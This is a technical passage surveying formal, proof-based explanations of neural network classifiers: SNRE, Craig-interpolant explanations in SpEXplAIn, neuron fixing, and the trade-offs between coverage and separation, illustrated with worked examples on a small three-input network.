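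SNRE describes A by a quadratic inequality, whose boundary can be an ellipse or another smooth curve, and learns which features to include. On test data, it had the highest PNS of 18 methods on all four datasets:

| Dataset | SNRE: first share | SNRE: second share | SNRE: PNS | Best other PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mushrooms | 99.0% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| loan delinquency | 100% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
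| phishing websites | 96.6% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| German credit | 88.2% | 86.1% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

The comparison may favour SNRE, which appears to have been scored on output regions it learned, while the other methods had fixed ones. On the loan data, all 18 methods had a second share of at least 97.8%, as one would expect if few applicants fall in the target region, so SNRE's 98.2% is weak evidence of its coverage there.

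Chen and colleagues say they don't aim to recover the exact decision region, which they consider too complex to interpret. A quadratic inequality is more explicit than a network, but it can be long. The SNRE model for phishing websites, for example, had 9,452 trainable parameters.

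## Explanations extracted from proofs, 2025 to 2026

When a solver finds no counterexample, it can return a proof that none exists. Labbaf and colleagues build explanations from such proofs. They take one input, called the sample, and have a solver prove that the network assigns it to its class. They then extract a formula from the proof that covers other inputs the network assigns to that class for the same reason. They don't have to choose the form of the formula in advance.

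The result is a space explanation, meaning any formula that is sufficient for the class, whatever the shape of its region. The survey by Sharygina and colleagues shows that several older kinds of explanation are special cases. These are examples for the sample (1, 1, 3) of the small three-input network, which belongs to c1:

| Kind of explanation | Example | Region | Coverage of c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
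| abductive | x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | line segment | 0% |
| distance-restricted | every feature within 1.2 of its sample value | cube | 18.3% |
| interval | x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 | box | 20.6% |
| other space explanation | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | prism | 54.9% |

A distance-restricted explanation covers only inputs near the sample. It usually has to fix some features as well, but here all inputs within a distance of 1.2 get the same class, so it doesn't need to fix any. Abductive and interval explanations give each feature its own value or range, so they cannot express the trade-off in the formula x1 + x3 ≥ 4, which allows a low x1 if x3 is high enough.

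### From a conflict to an explanation

The method starts with two sets of constraints that cannot hold together:

- **A**, the sample: x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3
- **B**, everything else: the network, the domain and "not c1"

A and B conflict because the network assigns the sample to c1. A Craig interpolant for A and B is a formula that follows from A, conflicts with B, and uses only variables that A and B share. The sample satisfies this formula because the formula follows from A. No permitted input outside c1 can satisfy it, because it conflicts with B, so it is sufficient for c1. The hidden neurons appear only in B, so the formula contains only input variables.

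Interpolants are a standard tool for proving programs correct, and solvers already have algorithms for computing them. For linear inequalities, these algorithms rely on Farkas' lemma. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) explains that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying some of them by positive numbers and adding the results gives an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −2. Adding only the multiplied inequalities from A gives an interpolant.

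In the small network, the domain already rules out "not c1" when h2 is inactive, so only the case with h2 active needs the sample. There, "not c1" requires 6x1 + 5x3 − 4x2 < 0, which the sample contradicts:

- x1 ≥ 1, multiplied by 6, gives 6x1 ≥ 6
- x3 ≥ 3, multiplied by 5, gives 5x3 ≥ 15
- x2 ≤ 1, multiplied by −4, gives −4x2 ≥ −4

The sum, 6x1 + 5x3 − 4x2 ≥ 17, is an interpolant. Any lower threshold down to 0 would also work, because the sample would still satisfy the formula, and the formula would still conflict with B. At 0, the formula is the exact rule for c1.

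One proof can therefore produce many explanations. SpEXplAIn, the tool that Labbaf and colleagues built on the solver OpenSMT2, offers five algorithms, called "stronger", "strong", "mid", "weak" and "weaker". A logically weaker formula admits more inputs. The "strong" algorithm adds up the inequalities from A, which gives the threshold 17. The "weak" algorithm adds up those from B and negates the result, which gives 0. With its usual setting, "mid" gives the halfway value, 8.5.

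The "stronger" algorithm keeps the inequalities from A separate where it can. *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2009) points out that the constraints from A used in the proof are already an interpolant if they contain no variables private to A. In this example, those constraints are x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3. The "weaker" algorithm instead splits up the inequalities from B and joins the negated pieces with "or". This example has only one piece, so the result is the same as for "weak".

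### Different proofs, different explanations

The solver could also have proved the conflict another way. When h2 is active, its sum x2 − x1 − x3 must be positive, but for the sample it is −3. The solver can stop there without looking at the outputs, and the interpolants are then different:

| Algorithm | Proof from the outputs | Coverage of c1 | Proof from the sum of h2 | Coverage of c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
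| stronger | x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 | 5.1% | the same | 5.1% |
| strong | 6x1 + 5x3 − 4x2 ≥ 17 | 42.8% | x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 3 | 34.9% |
| mid | 6x1 + 5x3 − 4x2 ≥ 8.5 | 76.4% | x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 1.5 | 65.1% |
| weak | 6x1 + 5x3 − 4x2 ≥ 0 | 100% | x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 0 | 91.5% |

All the formulas in the table are sufficient for c1, but their coverage ranges from 5.1% to 100%. The user chooses the algorithm, but the proof depends on the solver's internal search. When Labbaf and colleagues ran their tool on this sample, the first explanation resembled the sum of h2, so the solver probably took the second route.

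Getting an exact rule was also lucky, because a single plane separates the two classes in this network. In general, the proof needs the sample to refute several cases. Each of these cases then contributes its own inequality, and the interpolant joins the inequalities with "and", because an explanation has to rule out every way of leaving the class.

Class c2 shows this on a small scale. Take the sample (0, 4, 0) and the "mid" algorithm. The condition "not c2" holds whenever h2 is inactive, which means x2 − x1 − x3 ≤ 0. The left side is 4 for the sample, so halfway is 2. If h2 is active, "not c2" requires 4x2 − 6x1 − 5x3 ≤ 0. Here the sample gives 16, so halfway is 8. The explanation is:

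x2 − x1 − x3 ≥ 2 **and** 4x2 − 6x1 − 5x3 ≥ 8

It covers 12.5% of c2. With the "strong" algorithm, the thresholds would be 4 and 16, and only the sample itself would satisfy the formula.

### Generalize, Reduce and Capture

SpEXplAIn has three strategies, which users can combine. **Generalize** computes an interpolant, as above. It can start from a sample or an existing explanation, and the result always contains the starting region.

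A more general starting point doesn't always lead to a more general result. When Generalize starts from the abductive explanation x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, x2 appears only in B, so the interpolant cannot contain it. With the proof from the outputs, the "weak" algorithm returns 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16, which covers 80.5% of c1, compared with 100% when it started from the sample. With the proof from the sum of h2, the thresholds from A and B coincide, and the "strong", "mid" and "weak" algorithms all return x1 + x3 ≥ 4.

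**Reduce** looks for an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the explanation's conditions that still conflicts with B. The tool can then drop the other conditions, which the guarantee doesn't need. This shortens the formula and never shrinks its region. In the explanation of c2 above, either inequality is enough for the guarantee. Dropping the second raises coverage from 12.5% to 23.4%. Dropping the first leaves coverage unchanged, because the second implies it. Although their coverage differs, both results are irreducible, meaning that dropping any remaining condition would lose the guarantee.

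A solver can quickly produce a core that may not be irreducible. Finding an irreducible core takes further queries to test which conditions can be removed.

**Capture** generalises only some of the features and leaves the rest at their sample values. If x3 stays at 3, the "weak" algorithm gives 4x2 ≤ 6x1 + 15 when it uses the proof from the outputs. This is the exact boundary of c1 within that slice of the cube. The slice has no volume, so coverage of the whole class is 0%, but a person can plot the result and see how x1 and x2 interact. Fixing a value also simplifies the formula, as in an example by Labbaf and colleagues where setting x3 = 1 turns 2x1 + x3 ≥ 7 into x1 ≥ 3.

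### Heart attacks, obesity and handwritten digits

Labbaf and colleagues tested SpEXplAIn on three networks:

- a heart-attack model with 13 inputs, two classes and 50 hidden neurons
- an obesity model with 15 inputs, seven classes and 40 hidden neurons in three layers
- a classifier of MNIST digits with 784 inputs, ten classes and 200 hidden neurons

They explained 303 samples for the first network and 50 for each of the others. The table gives the average share of features that the explanation no longer fixes to their sample values ("relaxed"), and the average number of equations and inequalities ("terms"):

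| Algorithm | Heart attack: relaxed | Heart attack: terms | Obesity: relaxed | Obesity: terms | MNIST: relaxed | MNIST: terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | 0% | 20.1 | 0% | 29.0 | 0% | 927.3 |
| strong | 97% | 51.0 | 72% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| mid | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| weak | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 46.1 | 100% | 209.0 |
| weaker | 100% | 198.2 | 100% | 64.1 | 100% | 67,330.6 |

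Computing an explanation took about 0.04 seconds for the heart-attack model, 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the obesity model and about 10 seconds for the MNIST model, regardless of the algorithm.

The "stronger" explanations are useless here because they only restate the sample. In a network with many neurons, one case may require x1 ≥ 1 and another x1 ≤ 1, which together fix x1 at 1. At the other extreme, the weakest explanations of digits average 67,330 terms, over 300 times as many as the next weakest.

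Between these extremes, an explanation has about as many terms as the model has hidden neurons and rival classes combined. The heart-attack model has 50 hidden neurons and one rival class, and its explanations have 51 terms. The digit classifier has 200 hidden neurons and nine rival classes, for a total of 209. For obesity, the total is 46, very close to the averages in the table. This is likely because the proof uses one inequality to rule out the opposite phase of each neuron, and then one to rule out each rival class.

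If so, an input can satisfy one of these explanations only if it activates the same neurons as the sample. Each explanation then covers only inputs that share one on/off pattern of neurons, much like the input properties that Gopinath and colleagues found in 2019. These inputs may be a tiny part of the class.

### Comparison with intervals and single features

On the heart-attack model, Labbaf and colleagues compared Generalize, with the "weak" algorithm, with two methods that relax one feature at a time:

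| Method | Features relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Generalize | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

Generalize is faster because it needs only one query, but its formulas are more than five times as long. The 100% figure is also a poor measure of the region's size, because a feature counts as relaxed even if its value can barely change.

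The interval and Generalize regions overlapped, but neither contained the other, so direct comparisons were inconclusive. The interval method extends the region as far as possible along some features in a chosen order, while interpolation tends to expand it in several directions at once. Applying Generalize to an interval explanation produced a strictly larger region, but took 2.53 seconds and increased the average length to 63.5 terms.

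On the heart-attack model, Reduce with an irreducible core cut the "strong" explanations from 51 terms to 3.8, in about 17 seconds each, and the "weak" ones to 6.4 terms in 8 seconds. With the quick core, it only cut them to 44.6 and 38.8 terms, respectively. A reduced "strong" explanation and an unreduced "weak" one often overlapped without either containing the other, so choosing a logically weaker algorithm is no substitute for removing unnecessary conditions.

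Reduction produced formulas short enough for a person to read only on the smallest model. Labbaf and colleagues allowed two hours for all the samples in a dataset. On the obesity dataset, the search for irreducible cores ran out of time with every algorithm, and the quick core removed only about four to six terms from most explanations. On MNIST, even the quick core ran out of time, except with the "stronger" algorithm, where it removed nothing.

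Capture made reduction easier. For explanations of two chosen features in the heart-attack model, irreducible cores averaged 9.4 terms and took 2.5 seconds, compared with 17.4 terms and 7.9 seconds for the same slices of Generalize explanations. Capture's region was larger in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of features, and in most of the remaining cases the two regions were incomparable.

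One plotted slice links high risk to greater age and lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues say this relation resembles real-world phenomena. The blood pressure part is surprising, since high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor for heart attacks. The proof shows only that the network behaves this way when the other 11 features are fixed at one patient's values.

The paper also compares how running time grows in SpEXplAIn and VeriX, a tool from 2023 that computes abductive explanations. VeriX starts with every feature fixed, frees one at a time, and uses a verifier to check whether the prediction could now change. If it could, VeriX fixes the feature again. This takes one verifier query per feature, so VeriX's running time rose steeply as the images grew from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, while SpEXplAIn's stayed fairly stable. But increasing the number of hidden layers from one to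 four slowed VeriX moderately and SpEXplAIn much more.

### Fixing and guiding neurons

Deep networks are difficult for a general-purpose solver because it may have to consider both phases of every neuron in every layer. Running the network on the sample shows which phase each neuron is in. In September 2026, Kolárik and colleagues published a method that passes this information to the solver in two ways.

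**Fixing** a neuron means encoding only its phase at the sample. The solver then has fewer cases to check, but its proof applies only to inputs that keep the neuron in that phase. The method therefore adds the phase as a condition of the explanation. The guarantee still holds because the simplified network and the original give the same outputs for every input that meets these conditions.

For the sample (1, 1, 3), h1 is active and h2 is inactive. Fixing these phases makes "not c1" equivalent to 2x1 + x3 < 0, which is impossible in the domain. The phases are enough for the proof, so the explanation can consist of their two conditions alone, 2x1 + x3 > 0 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3. This explanation covers 91.5% of c1.

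**Guiding** a neuron is less drastic because both phases stay in the encoding. When the solver has to guess, it tries the sample's phase first, working from the first hidden layer to the last. A bad guess can slow the solver but cannot make the explanation incorrect. Kolárik and colleagues implement this by adding a true-or-false variable for each suggestion and having the solver set those variables to true before it uses its own rules for choosing.

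Fixing every neuron may be too restrictive. In the small network, it excludes the exact rule for c1, because part of c1 lies where h2 is active. Kolárik and colleagues therefore look for the neurons that matter near the class boundary. They use projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes an input to make the network less likely to predict the original class, while keeping the input close to the sample. Once the attack finds an input in another class, the method compares which neurons are active for that input and for the sample, and fixes only the neurons whose state is the same for both.

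An attack from (1, 1, 3) would have to activate h2 to reach c2, while h1 would normally stay active, so the method would fix only h1. With the proof from the outputs, the "weak" algorithm could again find 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, along with the extra condition 2x1 + x3 > 0. Together, the two conditions cover every member of c1 except (0, 0, 0).

The experiments compare four settings:

| Setting | Neurons fixed | Neurons guided |
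|---|---|---|
| Direct (the 2025 method) | none | none |
| Guide-all | none | all |
| Fix-all | all | none |
| Hybrid | those in the same phase at both inputs | all |

The settings that fix neurons skip any neuron whose sum is very close to zero at the sample, because fixing it could leave almost no room around the sample.

### Speed on deeper networks

Kolárik and colleagues explained 100 samples from each of five datasets: heart attacks, obesity, MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs, and German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their networks had 50 neurons per hidden layer, with up to eight hidden layers for the medical data and up to 14 for images. The time limit for each explanation was 5 minutes for medical data, 10 minutes for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 15 minutes for traffic signs.

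Direct never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. All three new settings scaled much better, including Guide-all, which still encodes the whole network. Fix-all was the fastest on the medical data and traffic signs, but it sometimes ran out of time on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though fixing had removed nearly all the cases. Kolárik and colleagues attribute this to the part of OpenSMT that solves systems of linear inequalities, which performed poorly on such tightly constrained problems. Hybrid was usually the fastest or second fastest.

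VeriX was much slower than the new settings on images, where it has to test up to 3,072 features one by one. On the heart-attack data, which has only 13 features, it was slightly faster than all the new settings. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods ran out of time. Fix-all still scaled well on traffic signs. VeriX failed on most image tasks but did well on the medical ones.

These results establish a clear advantage over the 2023 version of VeriX on deep image classifiers, but not over the best current tools. A newer version, VeriX+, uses its queries more efficiently, but Kolárik and colleagues could run it only on the simpler benchmarks with shallow networks. They leave a comparison with the 2025 method of Bassan and colleagues, which speeds up each query by simplifying the network, to future work.

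### Why fixing neurons can give larger regions

Kolárik and colleagues compared explanations for heart-attack networks with one to four hidden layers, using the "strong" algorithm. Direct and Guide-all gave equivalent explanations in 98% of cases. Although fixing neurons adds conditions, which could shrink the regions, Fix-all's region contained Guide-all's in every case and Hybrid's in 98%. Hybrid's region contained Guide-all's in 95%.

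They suggest that the region where the neurons keep their phases is still large, and that interpolation generalises more easily when there are fewer cases. Results on the small network suggest another reason. With the proof from the sum of h2, Direct's "strong" explanation is x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 3, because Direct leaves the threshold at the sample's value. Fix-all adds the phase condition, which has a threshold of 0. Coverage is 34.9% for Direct and 91.5% for Fix-all.

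This advantage should shrink or disappear with the "weak" algorithm, which already lowers the threshold to 0. Kolárik and colleagues did find that with weaker algorithms, the regions often overlapped but neither contained the other. Their conclusion that fixing neurons doesn't harm generality is therefore well supported for "strong" explanations of one small medical task, but less well supported elsewhere.

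For three MNIST digits, Kolárik and colleagues plotted how much pixels could darken while the explanation still guaranteed the class. Fix-all allowed more darkening than Guide-all, and both allowed much more than VeriX, which let only a few isolated pixels change. The plots looked similar for networks with one layer and with four.

The formulas behind these pictures can reach tens or hundreds of megabytes, while a VeriX explanation takes up a few kilobytes. Kolárik and colleagues argue that this size doesn't prevent interpretation, because computing a picture takes only seconds. But each picture shows one point in the region, and a person still cannot read the formula that defines the region.

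### Proving the class layer by layer

Kolárik and colleagues also tried fixing neurons in a method that doesn't use interpolation. It treats the network as a program that runs one layer at a time and looks for an invariant, which is a set of conditions on the values in each layer. The sample must satisfy the conditions on the inputs, the conditions on each layer must guarantee those on the next, and the conditions on the outputs must guarantee the class.

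For the sample (1, 1, 3), one invariant would be:

- inputs: x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3
- hidden layer: h1 ≥ 5 and h2 ≤ 0
- outputs: o1 ≥ 5 and o2 ≤ −5

The conditions on the inputs are the interval explanation from the start of this section. The other lines briefly describe how the network gets from those inputs to c1.

The program in the experiment generated candidate conditions from templates, such as "neuron i is at most some number", and kept those that passed the checks. On the medical networks, it mostly timed out with the full encoding, but with every neuron fixed it was clearly faster and solved some tasks that had previously timed out. It failed on all the image tasks. Kolárik and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Its main attraction is that the user controls the form of the conditions.

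### No guarantee of coverage

All these formulas have a separation of 100%, but they aren't guaranteed to cover the class. Each proof starts from a single sample and is valid whether the explanation covers almost the whole class or little more than that sample. The experiments count relaxed features and compare regions with one another, but they don't measure what share of a class an explanation covers.

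Joining explanations of several samples with "or" can raise coverage, but users also need an outer region, which contains the whole class, to tell how much of the class is still missing. With two classes, the negation of an explanation of c2 is an outer region for c1. Suppose the explanations are x2 ≤ x1 + x3 for c1 and x2 ≥ x1 + x3 + 2 for c2. They fill 83.3% and 2.1% of the cube, so c1 can fill at most 97.9% of it. The explanation of c1 must then cover at least 85.1% of the class, and it actually covers 91.5%. Labbaf and colleagues use the same idea to enclose the small network's decision boundary between two explanations.

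In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) had already used interpolation to find both necessary and sufficient conditions. They worked backwards from the outputs, one layer at a time, to find simple formulas that hold throughout the class region. For a Cartpole network, which pushes the cart left or right, they found a necessary condition for each action in under five minutes. Each condition was two linear inequalities joined with "or". Its negation, two inequalities joined with "and", is a sufficient condition for the other action. A controller based on these formulas achieved a perfect score, as the network had.

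These rules describe whole classes and are much shorter than most of SpEXplAIn's. The running time grew almost linearly with depth but exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, in tests that went up to only 20 neurons. Zhang and colleagues cite this exponential growth as a reason for developing their polytope method.

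## How coverage and separation trade off

An exact formula has 100% coverage and 100% separation, but the two trade off when the explanation language can't express the exact boundary of a class. Class c2 of the small three-input network, for example, has the exact rule 6x1 + 5x3 < 4x2, whose boundary is a sloping plane. An explanation that can only give each feature a range describes a box with sides parallel to the axes, so it must either include inputs from c1 or leave out part of c2.

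### The best single boxes for c2

In c2, x1 and x3 can take their largest values when x2 is at its maximum of 4, where the rule becomes 6x1 + 5x3 < 16. So x1 stays below 8/3 and x3 below 16/5, while x2 can lie anywhere between 0 and 4. The smallest box around c2 therefore has a volume of 8/3 × 4 × 16/5 = 512/15. Since c2 has a volume of 256/45, it fills exactly one sixth of the box.

For the largest box inside c2, note that lowering x1 or x3, or raising x2, never takes an input out of the class. The box should therefore start at x1 = 0 and x3 = 0 and go up to x2 = 4. That leaves an upper limit a for x1, an upper limit b for x3 and a lower limit t for x2. The corner closest to c1 is (a, t, b), and it stays on the right side of the boundary if 6a + 5b ≤ 4t, or equivalently

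6a + 5b + 4(4 − t) ≤ 16.

The volume is a × b × (4 − t). A product of positive terms with a fixed sum is largest when the terms are equal, so the volume is largest when 6a, 5b and 4(4 − t) each equal 16/3. This gives a = 8/9, b = 16/15 and t = 8/3, and a volume of 512/405, which is 2/9 of the class. One limit has to be strict because the classifier assigns ties to c1.

Other boxes lie between these two extremes:

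| Box for c2 | Coverage | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 < 8/9, x2 ≥ 8/3, x3 ≤ 16/15 | 22.2% | 100% |
| x1 ≤ 1.02, x2 ≥ 2.47, x3 ≤ 1.23 | 33.4% | 99.0% |
| x1 ≤ 4/3, x2 ≥ 2, x3 ≤ 8/5 | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| x1 ≤ 2, x2 ≥ 1, x3 ≤ 12/5 | 95.3% | 37.7% |
| x1 ≤ 8/3, x3 ≤ 16/5 | 100% | 16.7% |

Giving up the first percentage point of separation raises coverage by half, which is why methods that tolerate a few errors are appealing. *MAIRE* (2020) lets the user set a minimum precision, then looks for the box that contains the most data points while meeting that minimum. Activation patterns have a similar setting, the share of exceptions allowed per neuron.

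Tolerating some error increases coverage only if the method returns boxes with separation near the threshold. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) reports a test with a threshold of 99%, but the boxes that passed its statistical check had a separation close to 99.99%. For c2, a box of the same proportions with 99.99% separation would cover only 24.2% of the class.

Average coverage can hide the trade-off. In the experiments of *ReasonX* (2026), raising the confidence required of Anchors made its rules longer and less general, as expected. With the paper's own tool, which extracts rules from a decision tree that imitates the classifier, coverage rose instead. The paper attributes this rise to the tool returning rules for fewer inputs.

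### The same corner with more inputs

Both fractions get worse quickly as inputs are added. If we divide x1, x3 and 4 − x2 by their largest values in c2, the class becomes the corner of a unit cube where the coordinates add up to less than 1. The same corner exists for any number of inputs d.

The corner for d inputs has volume 1/d!. For two inputs, it is a triangle that fills half the square. For d inputs, the slice at height z is the corner for d − 1 inputs, scaled by 1 − z in every direction. The slice's volume is (1 − z)^(d−1)/(d − 1)!, and integrating it from z = 0 to z = 1 gives 1/d!.

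The corner touches every side of the cube, so the smallest box around it is the whole cube, which has a separation of 1/d!. The largest box inside has sides of 1/d, by the same argument as before, so its volume is 1/d^d and its coverage is d!/d^d.

| Inputs | Separation of the smallest box around the class | Coverage of the largest box inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 22.2% |
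| 5 | 0.83% | 3.8% |
| 10 | about 1 in 3.6 million | 0.036% |

The exact rule is still one inequality at every size, so the class itself hasn't become complicated.

Coverage collapses similarly on real data. Rocha Filho and colleagues also ran their Twostep method on linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a single linear inequality. With four features, the average box contained 521 of 748 blood donors, but only 51 of 1,372 banknotes. With 30 features, it contained 1.06 of 569 breast-cancer cases, and with 34 features, 1.02 of 351 radar readings. Both of these averages include the case being explained. The method widens one feature at a time, so its boxes are not the largest possible, but the formula for the corner suggests that larger ones would not help much.

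### What a richer language buys

Joining boxes with "or" raises the coverage of a sufficient condition. To see how fast, divide each axis of the rescaled corner into n equal steps, and take every box whose three sides are whole numbers of steps that add up to n. There are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such boxes, and together they cover (n − 1)(n − 2)/n² of the class:

| Boxes inside c2 | Coverage |
|---|---|
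| 1 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 37.5% |
| 36 | 72.0% |
| 406 | 90.2% |

With ten inputs, a staircase of this kind needs about 49 billion boxes to cover half of the corner, though a better arrangement would need fewer.

Necessary conditions improve when joined with "and" instead. For c2, the condition x2 > x1 + x3 has a separation of 53.3%. Every c2 input also satisfies 6x1 + 5x3 < 16, and adding this condition raises separation to 65.2% without reducing coverage.

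A linear relation replaces all of these pieces with one term, but a reader can no longer check one feature at a time, because whether x1 = 1 is low enough for c2 depends on x2 and x3. A curved or bent boundary still needs many linear pieces, as with the polytope unions for control tasks.

Formula length is therefore a third quantity in the trade-off, and it helps to report coverage as a function of length. Canizales and colleagues do this for sets of images with Maximum Coverage@K, the largest number of images that K explanations can account for together. Pareto-optimal synthesis does something similar for accuracy and simplicity.

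### Sufficient conditions for c1

All the formulas below guarantee c1, so they have 100% separation and differ only in coverage. The class has a volume of 2,624/45, or about 58.3.

| Sufficient condition for c1 | Volume | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | 0 | 0% |
| x1 in [1, 4] and x3 in [3, 4] | 12 | 20.6% |
| x1 ≥ 5/3 and x3 ≥ 6/5 | 26.1 | 44.8% |
| x1 ≥ 14/9, x2 ≤ 11/3 and x3 ≥ 16/15 | 26.3 | 45.1% |
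| x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 32 | 54.9% |
| x1 + x3 ≥ 3.2 | 43.5 | 74.6% |

The fourth row is the largest box that fits inside c1, calculated the same way as for c2. Even this box covers less of the class than x1 + x3 ≥ 4, which is also shorter. A more expressive language can thus both increase coverage and shorten the explanation.

The third row is the largest box that uses only two features. The extra condition in the fourth row adds just 0.3 percentage points of coverage. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza et al. (2025) look for the explanation of a decision that covers as much of the input space as possible. According to the documentation of a related tool, CRIL's *Coverage Reasons*, such an explanation may have more conditions than the guarantee requires. The results for the small network suggest that users should check how much coverage each extra condition adds.

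### Common classes flatter weak rules

The rule "everything is c1" has a separation of 91.1%, because c1 fills that much of the cube, but it rejects no c2 inputs. The necessary condition 3(x1 + x3) ≥ 2x2 rejects five sixths of them, although its separation is only 7.3 percentage points higher, at 98.4%.

The share of inputs outside the class that a formula rejects is therefore a useful measure alongside separation. It is 0% for "true", whatever the size of the class. For the smallest box around c2 it is 51.2%, so the box excludes about half of c1, even though five sixths of the inputs inside it belong to c1.

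### Volume and data can disagree

Coverage also depends on how one counts inputs. Of two sufficient conditions for c1, x2 ≤ x1 + x3 covers 91.5% of the class by volume, and x1 + x3 ≥ 3.2 covers 74.6%. If x2 always lies between 3.5 and 4 in practice, and inputs are otherwise spread evenly, the first formula covers 73.2% of the c1 inputs that occur, and the second covers 88.9%. The ranking reverses because x2 ≤ x1 + x3 gets most of its volume from low values of x2.

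Counting real instances avoids this problem, but a dataset may have too few points to distinguish two explanations, particularly when each covers only its own sample. Rocha Filho and colleagues therefore also generated 100 artificial instances around each real one, shifting every feature by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the datasets with 30 and 34 features, they reduced the maximum shift to 0.001 because the boxes might have covered none of the artificial points with larger shifts. Coverage measured this way depends heavily on the maximum shift chosen, and it describes the neighbourhood of known instances rather than the class.

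Some combinations of feature values may be impossible. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such constraints can produce a very large number of redundant explanations. They define an explanation's coverage as the set of instances it applies to, computed over either the whole feature space or a sample. In the small network, if x3 could never be lower than x2, then 5x3 would always be at least 4x2 and every possible input would be in c1. The formula "true" would then be exact for c1, although its separation by volume over the cube would still be 91.1%.

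### Measures of quality

The survey of abduction-based explanations by Sharygina and colleagues covers only sufficient conditions, so separation is already 100% and generality replaces coverage.

The most rigorous way to compare two explanations is a subset check. Explanation G is at least as general as F if no permitted input satisfies F but not G, which a solver can check without using the network. In the table for c1, each of these regions contains the one before it: x1 = 1 ∧ x3 = 3, the box in the second row, x1 + x3 ≥ 4, and x1 + x3 ≥ 3.2. But often neither region contains the other. For example, the largest box excludes (1, 1, 3), which the smaller box in the second row includes, so a subset check cannot rank them.

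Counting fixed features, as in the SpEXplAIn experiments, always gives a ranking, but a rough one. Volume is more informative, and the survey recommends first rescaling every feature to a common range, with adjustments if some features matter more. An explanation that fixes some features has zero volume, so one can instead compare the number of fixed features and the volume in the remaining dimensions.

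The survey suggests measuring readability by formula size, counted in terms, features or characters. These counts can rank formulas differently. The box "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3" has more terms than the exact rule for c1 (two versus one) but fewer features (two versus three).

A plot can replace a long formula, but only by reducing the explanation to two or three dimensions. A slice fixes the other features, while a projection shows every point that satisfies the explanation for some values of the other features. For c1, the projection onto x1 and x3 is the entire square, because x2 = 0 puts every such pair in the class. A slice at x2 = 4 shows the boundary 6x1 + 5x3 = 16, but a slice at x2 = 0 shows no boundary. Labbaf and colleagues had the same problem with their "weaker" explanations of the heart-attack model, which filled every plotted projection without covering the whole feature space.

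### Reading large formulas geometrically

In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues try to make the long formulas from proofs easier to read. They treat each formula as a convex region and extract simpler information from it in three ways, and they apply these methods to SpEXplAIn's explanations of heart-attack and digit classifiers.

The maximum diameter is the longest line segment inside the region. The method picks random pairs of points on the surface and keeps the pair that is furthest apart. Because the region is convex, the whole segment lies inside it, so the network gives every point on it the same class. One segment for age (X1) and cholesterol (X5), both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was

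0.3 ≤ X1 ≤ 1 and X5 = −0.096X1 + 0.24.

This is much shorter than the original formula. But it comes from a two-dimensional snapshot, and a segment has no volume. If the region is nearly round, its longest direction is not very informative, and the paper's test for near-roundness flagged four of the eight plotted examples.

A long segment may also reflect the domain more than the network. The exact region of c1 contains three of the cube's four long diagonals, which are all equally long. Two of them give the relations x1 = x2 = x3 and x1 = x2 = 4 − x3, neither of which shows where the class boundary lies.

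The minimum norm point is the region's closest point to zero. Zero means black in a digit image, so this point is roughly the darkest image whose class the explanation still guarantees. Leopardi and colleagues found that "strong" explanations produced dense, recognisable digits and "weak" ones produced sparse, fuzzy images, and they consider the strong ones more suitable for this purpose.

An explanation isn't better just because its closest point to zero looks like a digit. For the sample (1, 1, 3), one "strong" explanation was x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 3, whose closest point to zero is (1.5, 0, 1.5). The corresponding "weak" explanation, x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 0, is much more general, but its closest point is (0, 0, 0), a blank image. The example also casts doubt on the paper's claim that the closest point identifies the pixels that must be above zero. Both x1 and x3 are positive at (1.5, 0, 1.5), but (3,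 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3) also satisfy the strong explanation, so neither x1 nor x3 has to be positive.

The last method estimates volume from random points, as PREMAP does. These are the averages for the heart-attack explanations:

| Algorithm | Share of the full feature space | Share of two-feature snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.00077% | 0% |
| mid | 0.034% | 34% |
| weak | 0.35% | 49% |

These figures help fill a gap in the earlier experiments, which reported that "weak" explanations relaxed 100% of the features. The average weak explanation covers about 1/300 of the feature space. If its class filled half of that space, it would cover about 0.7% of the class. The snapshots make coverage look much larger because they ignore restrictions on the other 11 features.

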